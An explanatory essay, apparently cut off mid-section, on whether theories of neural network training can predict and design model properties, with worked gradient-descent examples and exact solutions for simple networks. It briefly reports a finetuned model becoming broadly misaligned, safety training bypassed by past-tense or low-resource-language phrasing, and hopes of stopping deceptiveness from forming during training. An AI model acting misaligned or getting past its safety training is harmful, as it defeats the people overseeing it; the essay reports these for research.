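# Theories of neural network training dynamics as a basis for predicting and designing models

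## Training as a process that can be measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights in small steps, sometimes more than a million. Training dynamics are the changes from step to step in the weights, the network's representations of its inputs, and its behaviour.

Most research on AI models starts after training ends. Researchers look inside the finished model, test it and, if they dislike what they find, train it a little more. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI has to explain training well enough to predict a model's properties, correct a run that is going wrong and design one that reliably produces the desired result. Judging that argument requires knowing what happens in a single training step and what a full run consists of.

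### One step

A network takes an input in numerical form, such as an image or text, and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that input.

Training also needs a score for how badly the network is doing, called the loss. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. Researchers often quote the perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. In this example the perplexity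 is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

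The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. If the network is trained on a single example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6, the squared-error loss is (2w − 6)². When w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and reduces the loss to 5.76. More steps at this rate bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero. A learning rate of 0.3 would have moved w from 1 to 5.8, well past 3, and increased the loss to 31.36.

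Real training programs do this for billions of weights at once. They estimate the gradient from a batch of examples, since using all the data at every step would take far too much computation, and they usually adjust the step separately for each weight.

### What goes into a run

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run by four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. The learning rule includes the starting weights and the hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate or the batch size. A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, usually picks the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, and sometimes with different behaviour.

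Olmo 3 is a convenient full-sized example because the Allen Institute for AI, which made it, published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the recipe for two sizes, with about 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The table compares the one-weight network's training with the first stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model's training.

| Ingredient | One-weight network | Olmo 3, 7B, first stage |
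|---|---|---|
| Architecture | output = w × input | transformer with about 7 billion weights |
| Data | one example | 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text |
| Objective | squared error | negative log-probability of the next token |
| Learning rule | start at w = 1, learning rate 0.05 | random start; learning rate climbs to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps, then falls to a tenth of that; about 4 million tokens per step |

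Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, whose distinctive part is the attention head. For each token, a head scores the earlier tokens for relevance and copies in a blend of their information, weighted by those scores. Each layer has many heads, and training determines which tokens each head scores highly. The best-studied kind are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before.

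Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Olmo 3 then goes through two shorter stages of the same kind, one on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question-answering, and the other on long documents. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards a user. Olmo 3 first imitates good answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse ones, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and the training program rewards the ones that score well. Because both the data and the objective change during training, a theory that covers only pretraining accounts for only part of the behaviour users see.

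### Everything on record, little foreseen

Simon and colleagues stress how open training is to inspection. Few sciences have this much access to their subject, since anyone who controls a training run can log any weight, activation, gradient or loss value and look up any training example.

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, only at chosen steps, because saving every step would take too much storage. The first stage of training Olmo 3 7B took about 1.4 million steps, and storing all the weights after each one, at two bytes a weight, would fill roughly 20 petabytes. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from that stage, the last at step 1,413,814. For Pythia, an older family of open models trained for 143,000 steps, it uses 27 checkpoints. Eleven of those fall within the first 512 steps, a spacing that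 makes sense only if a lot changes early in training.

Most people outside the large companies do not get even this much. Naomi Saphra, a coauthor of *Position*, points out in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely get to compare several runs of a large model.

Even with full access to a training run, developers can forecast little about its outcome with confidence. The main exception is the pretraining loss, which they can forecast with some confidence using fitted formulas known as scaling laws. The Olmo 3 team had every weight and document from its own run, but for the first stage of post-training its larger model, it still ran four learning rates side by side and compared the results, because theory at that stage is, in the words of Ettinger and colleagues, "less developed".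 In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues finetuned a language model (trained it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code, and it unexpectedly developed a broad range of worrying behaviours unrelated to code. Experts in a pre-registered survey also failed to predict this, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

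However, we can tell little from the loss about what a model is learning. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (ICLR Blogposts) gives the example of a bump in a language model's loss curve. The bump may mean that the model was just trained on a batch of gibberish, or that it is developing a basic ability, such as learning a task from examples in its prompt, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

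Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than to any hidden part. In the one-weight network, at a learning rate of 0.05, the error is multiplied by 0.6 at every step. After t steps it is −4 × 0.6ᵗ, so anyone can calculate its value at step 50 without running the program. In a network with billions of weights, by contrast, the slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others, and small changes in the hyperparameters can alter the whole course of training. The data add to the difficulty, because people can read every document in a training set and still have no compact description of the whole set.

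One can always find out what a training run will produce by carrying it out. A theory has to predict the result with less work than the run itself takes, and it is an open question which properties of a model can be predicted this way.

### Two questions about one behaviour

One can ask what in a trained model produces a behaviour, or why training led to that behaviour. Saphra gives the example of a neuron that activates when a model is about to write French. Raising the neuron's activation makes the model write more French, which is decent evidence about how this model works. It does not show why the model has such a neuron, or whether a second training run would produce one.

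Biderman and colleagues grant that the first question is useful, for instance to a company that must vouch for a product. But they object that an answer to it holds for only one set of weights, whereas an account of the training process should apply to any model the process produces. Still, for someone who has only the finished weights, the first question is often the only practical one.

Class-selective neurons are the usual example of how the first question can mislead. In networks that classify images, some neurons activate strongly for one class, such as cats, and weakly for all others. These neurons seemed useful for interpreting networks because a neuron with one recognisable meaning (a "monosemantic" neuron) is easy to understand, and it was natural to assume that the network relied on them. The standard test was to switch such neurons off in a trained network and see how much performance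 fell, which was often very little. A weakness of this test is that the network was trained with the neurons in place, and other neurons may duplicate their work.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, intervened in training instead. They gave each neuron an index:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average for the other classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. They added the average index to the loss so that gradient descent would push selectivity down or up, and trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting.

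In ResNet18, a standard image network, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 under a moderate penalty, and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy did not improve in two other networks. One kept its accuracy when selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5, and the other lost half a percent when it was cut fivefold. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had just shifted to combinations of neurons, which the penalty did not cover, and found that it had not.

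That left open why networks develop selective neurons that they can do without. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it fell again within a few more epochs, while the last block of layers stayed selective and continued to depend on its selective neurons. Strongly penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training clearly reduced accuracy, but applying the same penalty from the second epoch onwards did almost no harm. This suggests that the selective neurons in those layers of a finished network are left over from early training, when they were briefly useful, and are mostly unneeded afterwards.

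Only one of the three networks improved without class-selective neurons, and these neurons seem to help at the beginning of training. Later accounts tend to overstate the result, as when Biderman and colleagues write that the neurons turned out to damage performance. Even early in training the neurons aren't strictly necessary, because a mild penalty on selectivity from the start made little difference to ResNet-50, and networks slowly recovered when a strong penalty was removed after a few epochs. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective neurons serve as a crude shortcut while the network is still close to linear, but they leave the mechanism open. Class-selective neurons are also only one kind of interpretable neuron. A neuron that responded to wheels would have a clear meaning but a low class-selectivity index, because cars, buses and bicycles would all activate it.

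So the episode counts against inferring that a network needs a neuron because the neuron is easy to read, but much less against reading neurons at all. Many researchers had given up on single neurons in language models and turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into cleaner parts, but reading neurons has since come back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations using the model's own neurons are just as sparse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger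 number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Explanations written in neurons would presumably be longer for larger models.

Training history has also contributed to this revival. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that offers a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, when positive and negative activations are treated separately. Many of the apparent exceptions make sense once one follows them through training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the finished model, detecting "iy" and detecting "do it yourself" look like unrelated functions.

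## What the proposals ask of a theory

Following one neuron through training, as Cammarata did, explains only that neuron. In a paper for the 2026 meeting of ICML, a major machine learning conference, Biderman and colleagues argue for a much broader theory that would let researchers predict what properties a training run will produce. Simon and colleagues proposed a theory of training modelled on physics in April 2026, and older proposals borrowed from biology. All these proposals hold that researchers should study training, but they differ on what a theory should explain and what would count as explaining it.

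### The case against patching

Biderman and colleagues see in AI the habit that film-makers call "fix it in post", which means leaving a problem from the shoot to be corrected in post-production. A developer trains a large model on barely curated data, finds that it does something unwanted, and asks what further finetuning would suppress the behavior, but rarely asks why the model came to behave that way.

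One of their examples is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before. Google Photos misclassified Black users as apes, and after years of failed repairs Google turned off primate recognition. Safety training can be just as shallow. People have bypassed it by phrasing a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further finetuning on harmless data can undo it.

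These cases are good evidence that patches leave causes in place, but weaker evidence that understanding training would have led to a better remedy, because in most of them nobody has found one. Biderman and colleagues concede the lack of a remedy for a simple version of the DALL-E problem, in which a developer wants the proportion of women in generated images of each profession to match US labour statistics. Giving the training images the same proportion of women does not achieve this, and no known training method does.

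### Prediction, intervention and design

Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by what researchers can do, at three levels. Prediction means using the training setup to forecast one of the model's properties during the run or, better, before it starts. Intervention means noticing that a run is heading toward an undesirable result and redirecting it before it ends. Design means choosing the properties first and then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them.

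Prediction requires claims definite enough to check. To intervene during training, researchers also need to know how a property develops, because they can't work out what to change halfway through from a forecast of its final value alone. To design models, they must also know which properties are stable enough to aim at. A behaviour that appears with one random seed but not another is a poor target, even if researchers understand a single run well.

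In the abstract on the ICML website, Biderman and colleagues place scaling laws at the first level, but only for loss. They are less clear about how strict the third level is. In the paper's own abstract they ask for procedures that "more reliably produce" desired properties, but in the conclusion they ask for procedures that "guarantee" them. A recipe that works in 19 runs out of 20 might be good enough for a developer, but it wouldn't guarantee the properties.

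The levels are meant as signs of progress toward a theory that explains why training produces the behaviours it does. Biderman and colleagues point out that people could reach the levels without such a theory. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying enough configurations, without knowing why either worked.

The one-weight network from the previous section makes the difference concrete. Anyone who logs a few steps at a learning rate of 0.05 can spot that the error shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each time, and extrapolate correctly. But the fitted curve is no help at a different learning rate. For that one needs the gradient, which shows that for an input x and a learning rate η, each step multiplies the error by

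1 − 2x²η

With x = 2 and η = 0.05, this is 0.6. With η = 0.3 it is −1.4, so the error changes sign and grows, as in the earlier example. For this input, the error grows at any learning rate above 0.25.

A search over learning rates can mislead in the same way. On this network it would find that 0.125 is perfect, because it removes the whole error in one step. But on an example with the input 4, the same learning rate would make the factor 1 − 32 × 0.125 = −3, and the error would triple in size at every step. Someone who knew the formula would have divided the learning rate by four for that input.

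Biderman and colleagues call the three abilities necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. This is slightly at odds with their claim that each level requires everything below it, since by their own account a blind search could achieve design without any ability to predict. The ordering seems right for people who work from a theory, but less so for those who work by trial and error.

### Standards from older sciences

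For a broader standard, Biderman and colleagues turn to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who listed five marks of a good theory in *The Essential Tension* (1977). They follow later writers in splitting one of the five, consistency, into two:

- empirical accuracy: its predictions about the world are correct
- internal consistency: its claims do not contradict one another
- external consistency: it fits with other accepted theories
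- scope: it reaches beyond the facts that its inventors wanted to explain
- simplicity: it rests on few independent assumptions
- fruitfulness: it leads researchers to new phenomena or new connections

Scaling laws do well on accuracy but less well on scope, since a formula fitted to one family of architectures may not hold for another. Most AI research can't be scored on these criteria because it doesn't propose a theory. Biderman and colleagues think it makes no sense to judge the field this way until more of its researchers do.

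Biderman and colleagues put most weight on predictions made before the experiment, and their example is Darwin's moth. In 1862 Darwin came across an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that it was pollinated by a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the bottom, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin had no equation, and Biderman and colleagues accept looser reasoning of this kind as long as it gives reliable predictions. They complain that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely commit to predictions beforehand.

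Under the proposals, researchers would also treat a model as a snapshot of its training. They would follow a run step by step, or change the training conditions across many runs and compare the results.

The last requirement in the proposals is that researchers decide openly what to treat as noise. Anyone who averages results over several seeds has already decided that the differences between seeds need no explanation. This is often reasonable, but in some experiments, networks that differ only in their seed fall into groups that generalize differently, which an average would hide. Saphra uses this variation to study how a model's internal structure relates to its behaviour. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many runs that differ only at random, she told Quanta Magazine, they are probably linked, and a single finished model could not support so strong a claim.

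A similar choice arises when researchers ask which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again. Others keep the actual run fixed and estimate how much each example affected that particular model. Examples seen late in training have more influence, so an example that mattered in the actual run only because it came near the end may hardly matter on average over reshuffled runs. Biderman and colleagues say that published work often confuses the two questions. They make the same complaint about researchers who draw conclusions about "language models" from models whose training text is often at least 90% English, although models trained in exactly the same way learn some languages more easily than others.

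### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect learning mechanics. Mechanics is the study of how forces move objects. Training moves a model through the space of possible weights, and the gradient plays the part of the force. Their title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, is a forecast, which they support with five lines of evidence:

- Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
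- Very large networks become easier to describe if one treats their width or depth as infinite, much as a roomful of gas is easier to describe than a hundred molecules.
- Simple formulas fit certain overall measurements, such as the final loss.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, and work out, for example, how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider.
- Networks with different architectures and training data often develop similar internal representations.

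These are different kinds of evidence. Researchers derive the results about solvable networks and infinite limits from the equations of training. They found the formulas for loss by observation and still can't fully derive them. In an interview with Imbue, the AI company where he is a research fellow, Simon compared such formulas to the gas laws, which chemists found by measurement and which later pointed towards molecules. Similar representations are mainly a reason to hope that a general theory is possible, and Simon and colleagues note that how similar they look depends heavily on the measure used.

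Learning mechanics mainly studies aggregate quantities, taken over many weights or examples, and aims to predict the average case accurately. Classical learning theory mostly looked for guarantees, such as a proof that a model's error on new data cannot exceed some limit. For large neural networks, these guarantees tend to be far too pessimistic. If a network's measured error is 8.5%, a proof that the error is below 60% may be correct but useless, whereas a calculation that gives 8% would be very useful even without a guarantee.

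Simon and colleagues list seven things they want from the theory:

- *Fundamental*: it starts from a basic description of training. Researchers may assume things about the weights along the way, but should eventually derive those assumptions too.
- *Mathematical*: its statements are quantitative and unambiguous.
- *Predictive*: simple, repeatable experiments can check every major claim.
- *Comprehensive*: one picture covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights, while leaving out most of the detail.
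- *Intuitive*: insight matters more than technical difficulty.
- *Useful*: developers need much less hyperparameter tuning and can predict the effects of a dataset, and safety work gets firmer foundations.
- *Humble*: its limits are explicit. They expect it to break down for many small or hand-built networks.

The programme comes closest to intervention and design in its sixth item, though Simon and colleagues leave most questions about behaviour to others. They divide the study of neural networks into physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and circuits inside trained networks, is the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology. Simon argued to Imbue for having all three on the grounds that it is very hard to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but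 impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

Interpretability therefore links the physics to the psychology. Interpretability researchers often assume, for instance, that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's activations, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Simon and colleagues hope to work out when training makes such assumptions true. That would help people interpret a trained model, but predicting what the model will do would take further work.

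### Embryos and evolution

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed explaining a neural network by the steps through which it forms, as developmental biologists explain an organism by its growth from an embryo. They took these steps to be phase transitions, in which part of the network's internal structure forms abruptly. The formation of induction heads was one of their two main examples. They planned to detect the transitions with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and hoped that the record of transitions would reveal the structure of the final network.

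For safety, Hoogland and colleagues wanted to be able to tell when a structural change happens, which weights it involves and how it fits with what the network has already learned. Ideally, developers could then prevent a dangerous ability such as deceptiveness from forming, or stop the training run. In the comments on the proposal, johnswentworth gave a perhaps better argument than the original for focusing on transitions. Between transitions, a model changes slowly enough for people to predict its later behavior by extrapolation. Extrapolation fails at the transitions, so they are the most important changes to detect for safety.

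Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways in which their agenda could fail. Too few of the important structures might form in transitions, or transitions might happen so constantly that nobody could sort them. Each transition might involve most of the network, forcing researchers to reinterpret the whole model every time. Or the structures might be too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the final model. The theory also describes transitions in a probability distribution over possible networks, while a training run follows a single network, and the connection between the two was a conjecture. In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in AI alignment, but she would have put generalization at its centre, whether or not phase transitions play a part.

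Saphra compares training to evolution. *Interpretability Creationism*, her essay for The Gradient, applies its title phrase to methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it got there. Adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, she told Quanta Magazine that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that uses random batches of data. A trait may be left over from an earlier stage, as class-selective neurons seem to be, and anyone who sees only the end result is likely to invent a purpose for it.

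Her practical advice is that researchers who have an explanation of a finished model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense. When a reader of the developmental agenda brought this up, Hoogland replied that the agenda differed mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions as singular learning theory describes them. Saphra's version is safer because it doesn't depend on that theory. It also offers less, because it can expose a false explanation but provides no way to forecast anything.

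### Where the proposals part

| Proposal | What it would explain | Main method | Model science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | particular properties, such as a bias or memorized text | predictions made in advance, then controlled changes to training | several, including evolution and aerodynamics |
| Simon and colleagues | aggregate quantities, such as loss | mathematics from first principles, checked by experiment | physics |
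| Hoogland and colleagues | when and how internal structures form | detecting phase transitions | developmental biology |
| Saphra in Quanta Magazine | why a structure exists at all | following it through training and across runs | evolutionary biology |

The differences matter most when a developer is worried about one specific behaviour. One example is the language model that learned to write insecure code and became broadly misaligned. Biderman and colleagues think a science of training should forecast this kind of result. Simon and colleagues place the study of a model's personality under psychology, the level farthest from their own. A learning mechanics that met all seven of their requirements might predict that model's loss very accurately without predicting that it would become misaligned.

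However, causal experiments on named properties can be hard to generalize. When Leavitt and Morcos suppressed class-selective neurons, accuracy improved in only one of their three networks. Their experiment provides no formula for predicting the effect in a fourth network, whereas a mathematical theory is supposed to provide one.

The two groups also set different standards for a prediction. Biderman and colleagues would accept a qualitative one, such as Darwin's prediction of the moth, but Simon and colleagues insist that a mechanics must be quantitative. Simon and colleagues cite *Position* as one of many calls to make machine learning more systematic, and they expect learning mechanics to provide the foundation for doing so. They may be right, but several of the results that *Position* praises came from experiments that didn't need such a foundation.

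### Objections and replies

Many practitioners see no need for such a theory, since they have made enormous progress by running large experiments, comparing benchmark scores and fixing whatever went wrong. Biderman and colleagues don't dispute the progress, but they reply that without a theory developers can't anticipate failures, and that what works at one scale may not work at the next. Saphra learned this as a student training networks on messy social media text. The natural approach was to start with something tidier, such as the Wall Street Journal, but she told Quanta Magazine that an easy task early in training turns out to be "poison" when one tries to scale up. Kunin, who wrote the learning mechanics paper with Simon, told Imbue that it is much harder to see how a choice will affect the result in AI than in bridge design, because an engineer decides the shape of the bridge, whereas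 an AI developer chooses only the conditions under which a model forms.

The history of flight, which both groups cite, supports their case less than they suggest. According to Biderman and colleagues, the Wright brothers advanced by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiling tables, and a full theory of flight came later. This is a good argument for careful measurement, but it also suggests that engineers can get quite far with such tables before they have a full theory.

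Another common objection is that neural networks are too complex for theory, or that training is too random. Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics deal successfully with random processes. Others complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues argue that the systems worth explaining are recent and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. They also think theorists can be useful before they explain a whole language model, since a "local theory" of one part of training can help by itself.

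I find the appeal to thermodynamics only half convincing.

Randomness averages out in a gas because the molecules are interchangeable, while the weights of a trained network are not. A reader made a similar point in the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC's critical review of the learning mechanics paper, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. Almost any large collection of molecules behaves like a gas, but the strength at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that piece. Loss, like the behavior of a gas, seems not to depend on such details, but nobody yet knows how many of the properties that matter for safety do.

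Some safety researchers object that they can't wait for a theory, because companies are releasing models now. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary and want to add to them, not replace them. They also blame recurring failures such as jailbreaks on the habit of patching, which goes beyond the evidence, since there is no model made safe by design to compare with. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, draws a parallel with steam engines, where preventing disasters required a scientific understanding of the engine. But Simon told Imbue that he expects the separate pockets of theory to connect in the next decade or so, which is too late for models being released now. A better reply to the objection is that partial results are useful before the theory is complete. A reliable forecast can prevent a failed training run, and a timely intervention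 can stop a harmful behaviour from taking hold.

Others think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of training. Very different architectures do about equally well on many tasks, which suggests that the data explains much of their performance. Simon and colleagues reply that both theories are necessary and count a theory of data as part of their own project. The reader who raised fracture strength went further, arguing that if such sophisticated theory explains so little about the best language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but no one has a principled way to derive this from the three loss functions alone.

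LawrenceC answered that generalization depends on the learner as well as the data, since a rock doesn't generalize from any amount of data. LawrenceC added that the failure of one kind of theory is no evidence that another will succeed, or even that a satisfying explanation exists. Both points seem right, but developers change their data far more freely than their learning rule, so a theory that can't take a description of the data as input will be of limited use for design.

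To the suggestion that AI systems will do the research instead, both groups reply that people will still need an account they can understand.

LawrenceC's own criticism in *Quick Paper Review* is that learning mechanics has mostly rederived facts already known from experiment. The main exception is a set of rules for adjusting hyperparameters as networks grow, and even there LawrenceC doubted that the theory was needed. By the standard of Darwin's moth, this is a serious criticism. LawrenceC also objected that the programme offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned, let alone of auditing it. Simon and colleagues never promised that and leave particular networks to interpretability, so this objection applies more to their title than to their programme.

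A few days later LawrenceC partly withdrew the first criticism, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. While reading more about infinitely wide networks, LawrenceC had found a line of work in which researchers built on one another's results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. LawrenceC still considered the strong version of the claim "far from established". That version would explain why trained networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features a network learns. A reader doubted that the hyperparameter rules could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. LawrenceC agreed that the rules by themselves have little bearing on safety, and had brought them up only as evidence that theory can produce something practical.

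## Networks simple enough to solve exactly

Physicists often study a complicated system through a simpler case that they can solve, such as the hydrogen atom, and Simon and colleagues recommend doing the same with neural networks. The one-weight network from the first section can be solved exactly, but its error shrinks by the same factor at every step, whereas real networks often learn in jumps, with long stretches in which the loss barely changes. Adding one layer of weights is enough to produce these jumps.

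### Two layers of weights

A deep linear network is a neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies no nonlinear function. Multiplying by two matrices in a row, W₁ and then W₂, is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so the network has little practical use. But gradient descent adjusts the two matrices separately, and the gradient for each depends on the current value of the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the resulting equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

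They assumed squared error and a learning rate small enough to treat training as continuous, an idealization called gradient flow. They also assumed whitened inputs, which means that all the inputs have the same variance and are uncorrelated with one another. The weights then follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here t counts passes through the training data, τ is one divided by the learning rate, and the matrix C holds the correlations between inputs and desired outputs.

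Singular value decomposition then splits C into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s gives the strength of the connection. If the inputs identify animals and the outputs list their features, one mode might connect the birds with wings and feathers.

Saxe and colleagues then chose starting weights that line up with the modes, so that each mode has its own route through the hidden layer and does not interfere with the others. Two numbers now describe each mode, w₁ for its weight into the hidden layer and w₂ for its weight out of it:

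τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

The product a = w₁w₂ is the strength with which the network currently represents the mode, and training moves it towards s. By the product rule,

τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)

If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the remaining error, which also drives the one-weight network. The factor 2a is new, and it means that a mode grows in proportion to how much of it the network already has. Growth is therefore very slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the error runs out. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

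a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

where a₀ is the starting strength. The mode reaches half its target at

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

Suppose a network has two modes to learn, with s = 3 and s = 1, and both start at a₀ = 0.001. The stronger mode reaches half its target after about 1.33τ and the weaker one after about 3.45τ. When the stronger mode reaches 90% of its target, at 1.70τ, the weaker one is still at 3%. A smaller a₀ lengthens the wait before each mode rises, but the rise from 10% to 90% always takes about 2.2τ/s, so learning looks more abrupt.

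A single layer of weights would learn both modes at the same relative speed and bring each to half strength after 0.69τ, with no plateau. The plateaus and the ordering come from multiplying weights together.

Training normally starts from random weights, which have no particular alignment, so Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations started from small random weights. The training set had 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches shared most of their features. One network was linear, and the other used tanh, an S-shaped function, in its hidden layer. The formula approximated both reasonably well, although competition between modes and the nonlinearity delayed learning. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match with the tanh network probably depended on the task, and that their solutions should become inaccurate once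 neurons leave their nearly linear range.

The analysis also helped in choosing starting weights that speed up training, a modest example of design. In theory, a very deep linear network can learn almost as fast as a shallow one, provided that no mode starts out too weak. The usual random starting weights violate this condition, because a product of many random matrices shrinks most modes to almost nothing and greatly enlarges a few. Random orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it, avoid the problem. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Learning time grew with depth when they used the usual starting weights, but not when they used orthogonal ones.

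### Linearizing in the weights

The other common simplification keeps the nonlinear neurons and makes the output linear in the weights instead. Near the starting weights θ₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here is that of the output, so it lists how strongly each weight affects the network's answer for x. If one replaces the network with the right-hand side, these gradients never change, and training becomes linear regression on a very large set of fixed features. With half the squared error as the loss, one step on an example x′ with correct answer y′ changes the output for x by

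η · K(x, x′) · (y′ − f(x′))

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). The function K is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much learning about x′ carries over to x.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that with conventional starting weights, the kernel stays fixed throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, so the approximation becomes exact. Roughly, when more weights contribute to the output, each has to move less.

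With a fixed kernel, theorists can predict test error without training anything. They split the kernel into patterns, much as Saxe and colleagues split the correlations, and each pattern i has an eigenvalue λᵢ. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) derives equations for the test error from these eigenvalues. In the simplest case, without noise, training on n examples recovers on average a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the target's component along pattern i, where κ is set so that the fractions add up to n. The number of examples therefore fixes the total of these fractions, and the patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of it. Simon and colleagues report that predictions of this kind are accurate for networks in the linearized regime.

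When a network's kernel is fixed, its features, or hidden representations, hardly change during training, so it cannot learn which properties of the input matter. As a result, the theory often predicts that networks need far more data than they do.

Holding the kernel fixed can cause a large error, as the two-weight example shows. The output w₁w₂x has the kernel (w₁² + w₂²)xx′, whose first factor appeared in the derivation above. When a₀ is 0.001, this factor starts at 0.002 and grows to 6 for the stronger mode. A theory that held it at 0.002 would predict that the stronger mode takes nearly 350τ to reach half strength, but it takes 1.33τ.

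### Lazy and rich training

Freezing the kernel works much better from a different starting point. If w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 10, the output is still zero, but the factor w₁² + w₂² is 100. To reach a strength of 3, w₁ only has to rise to about 0.3, and the factor changes by less than 0.2%. The table gives the time each mode takes to reach half strength.

| Network and starting weights | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 1 |
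|---|---|---|
| One layer, starting at 0 | 0.69τ | 0.69τ |
| Two layers, both weights about 0.03 | 1.33τ | 3.45τ |
| Two layers, weights 0 and 10 | 0.007τ | 0.007τ |

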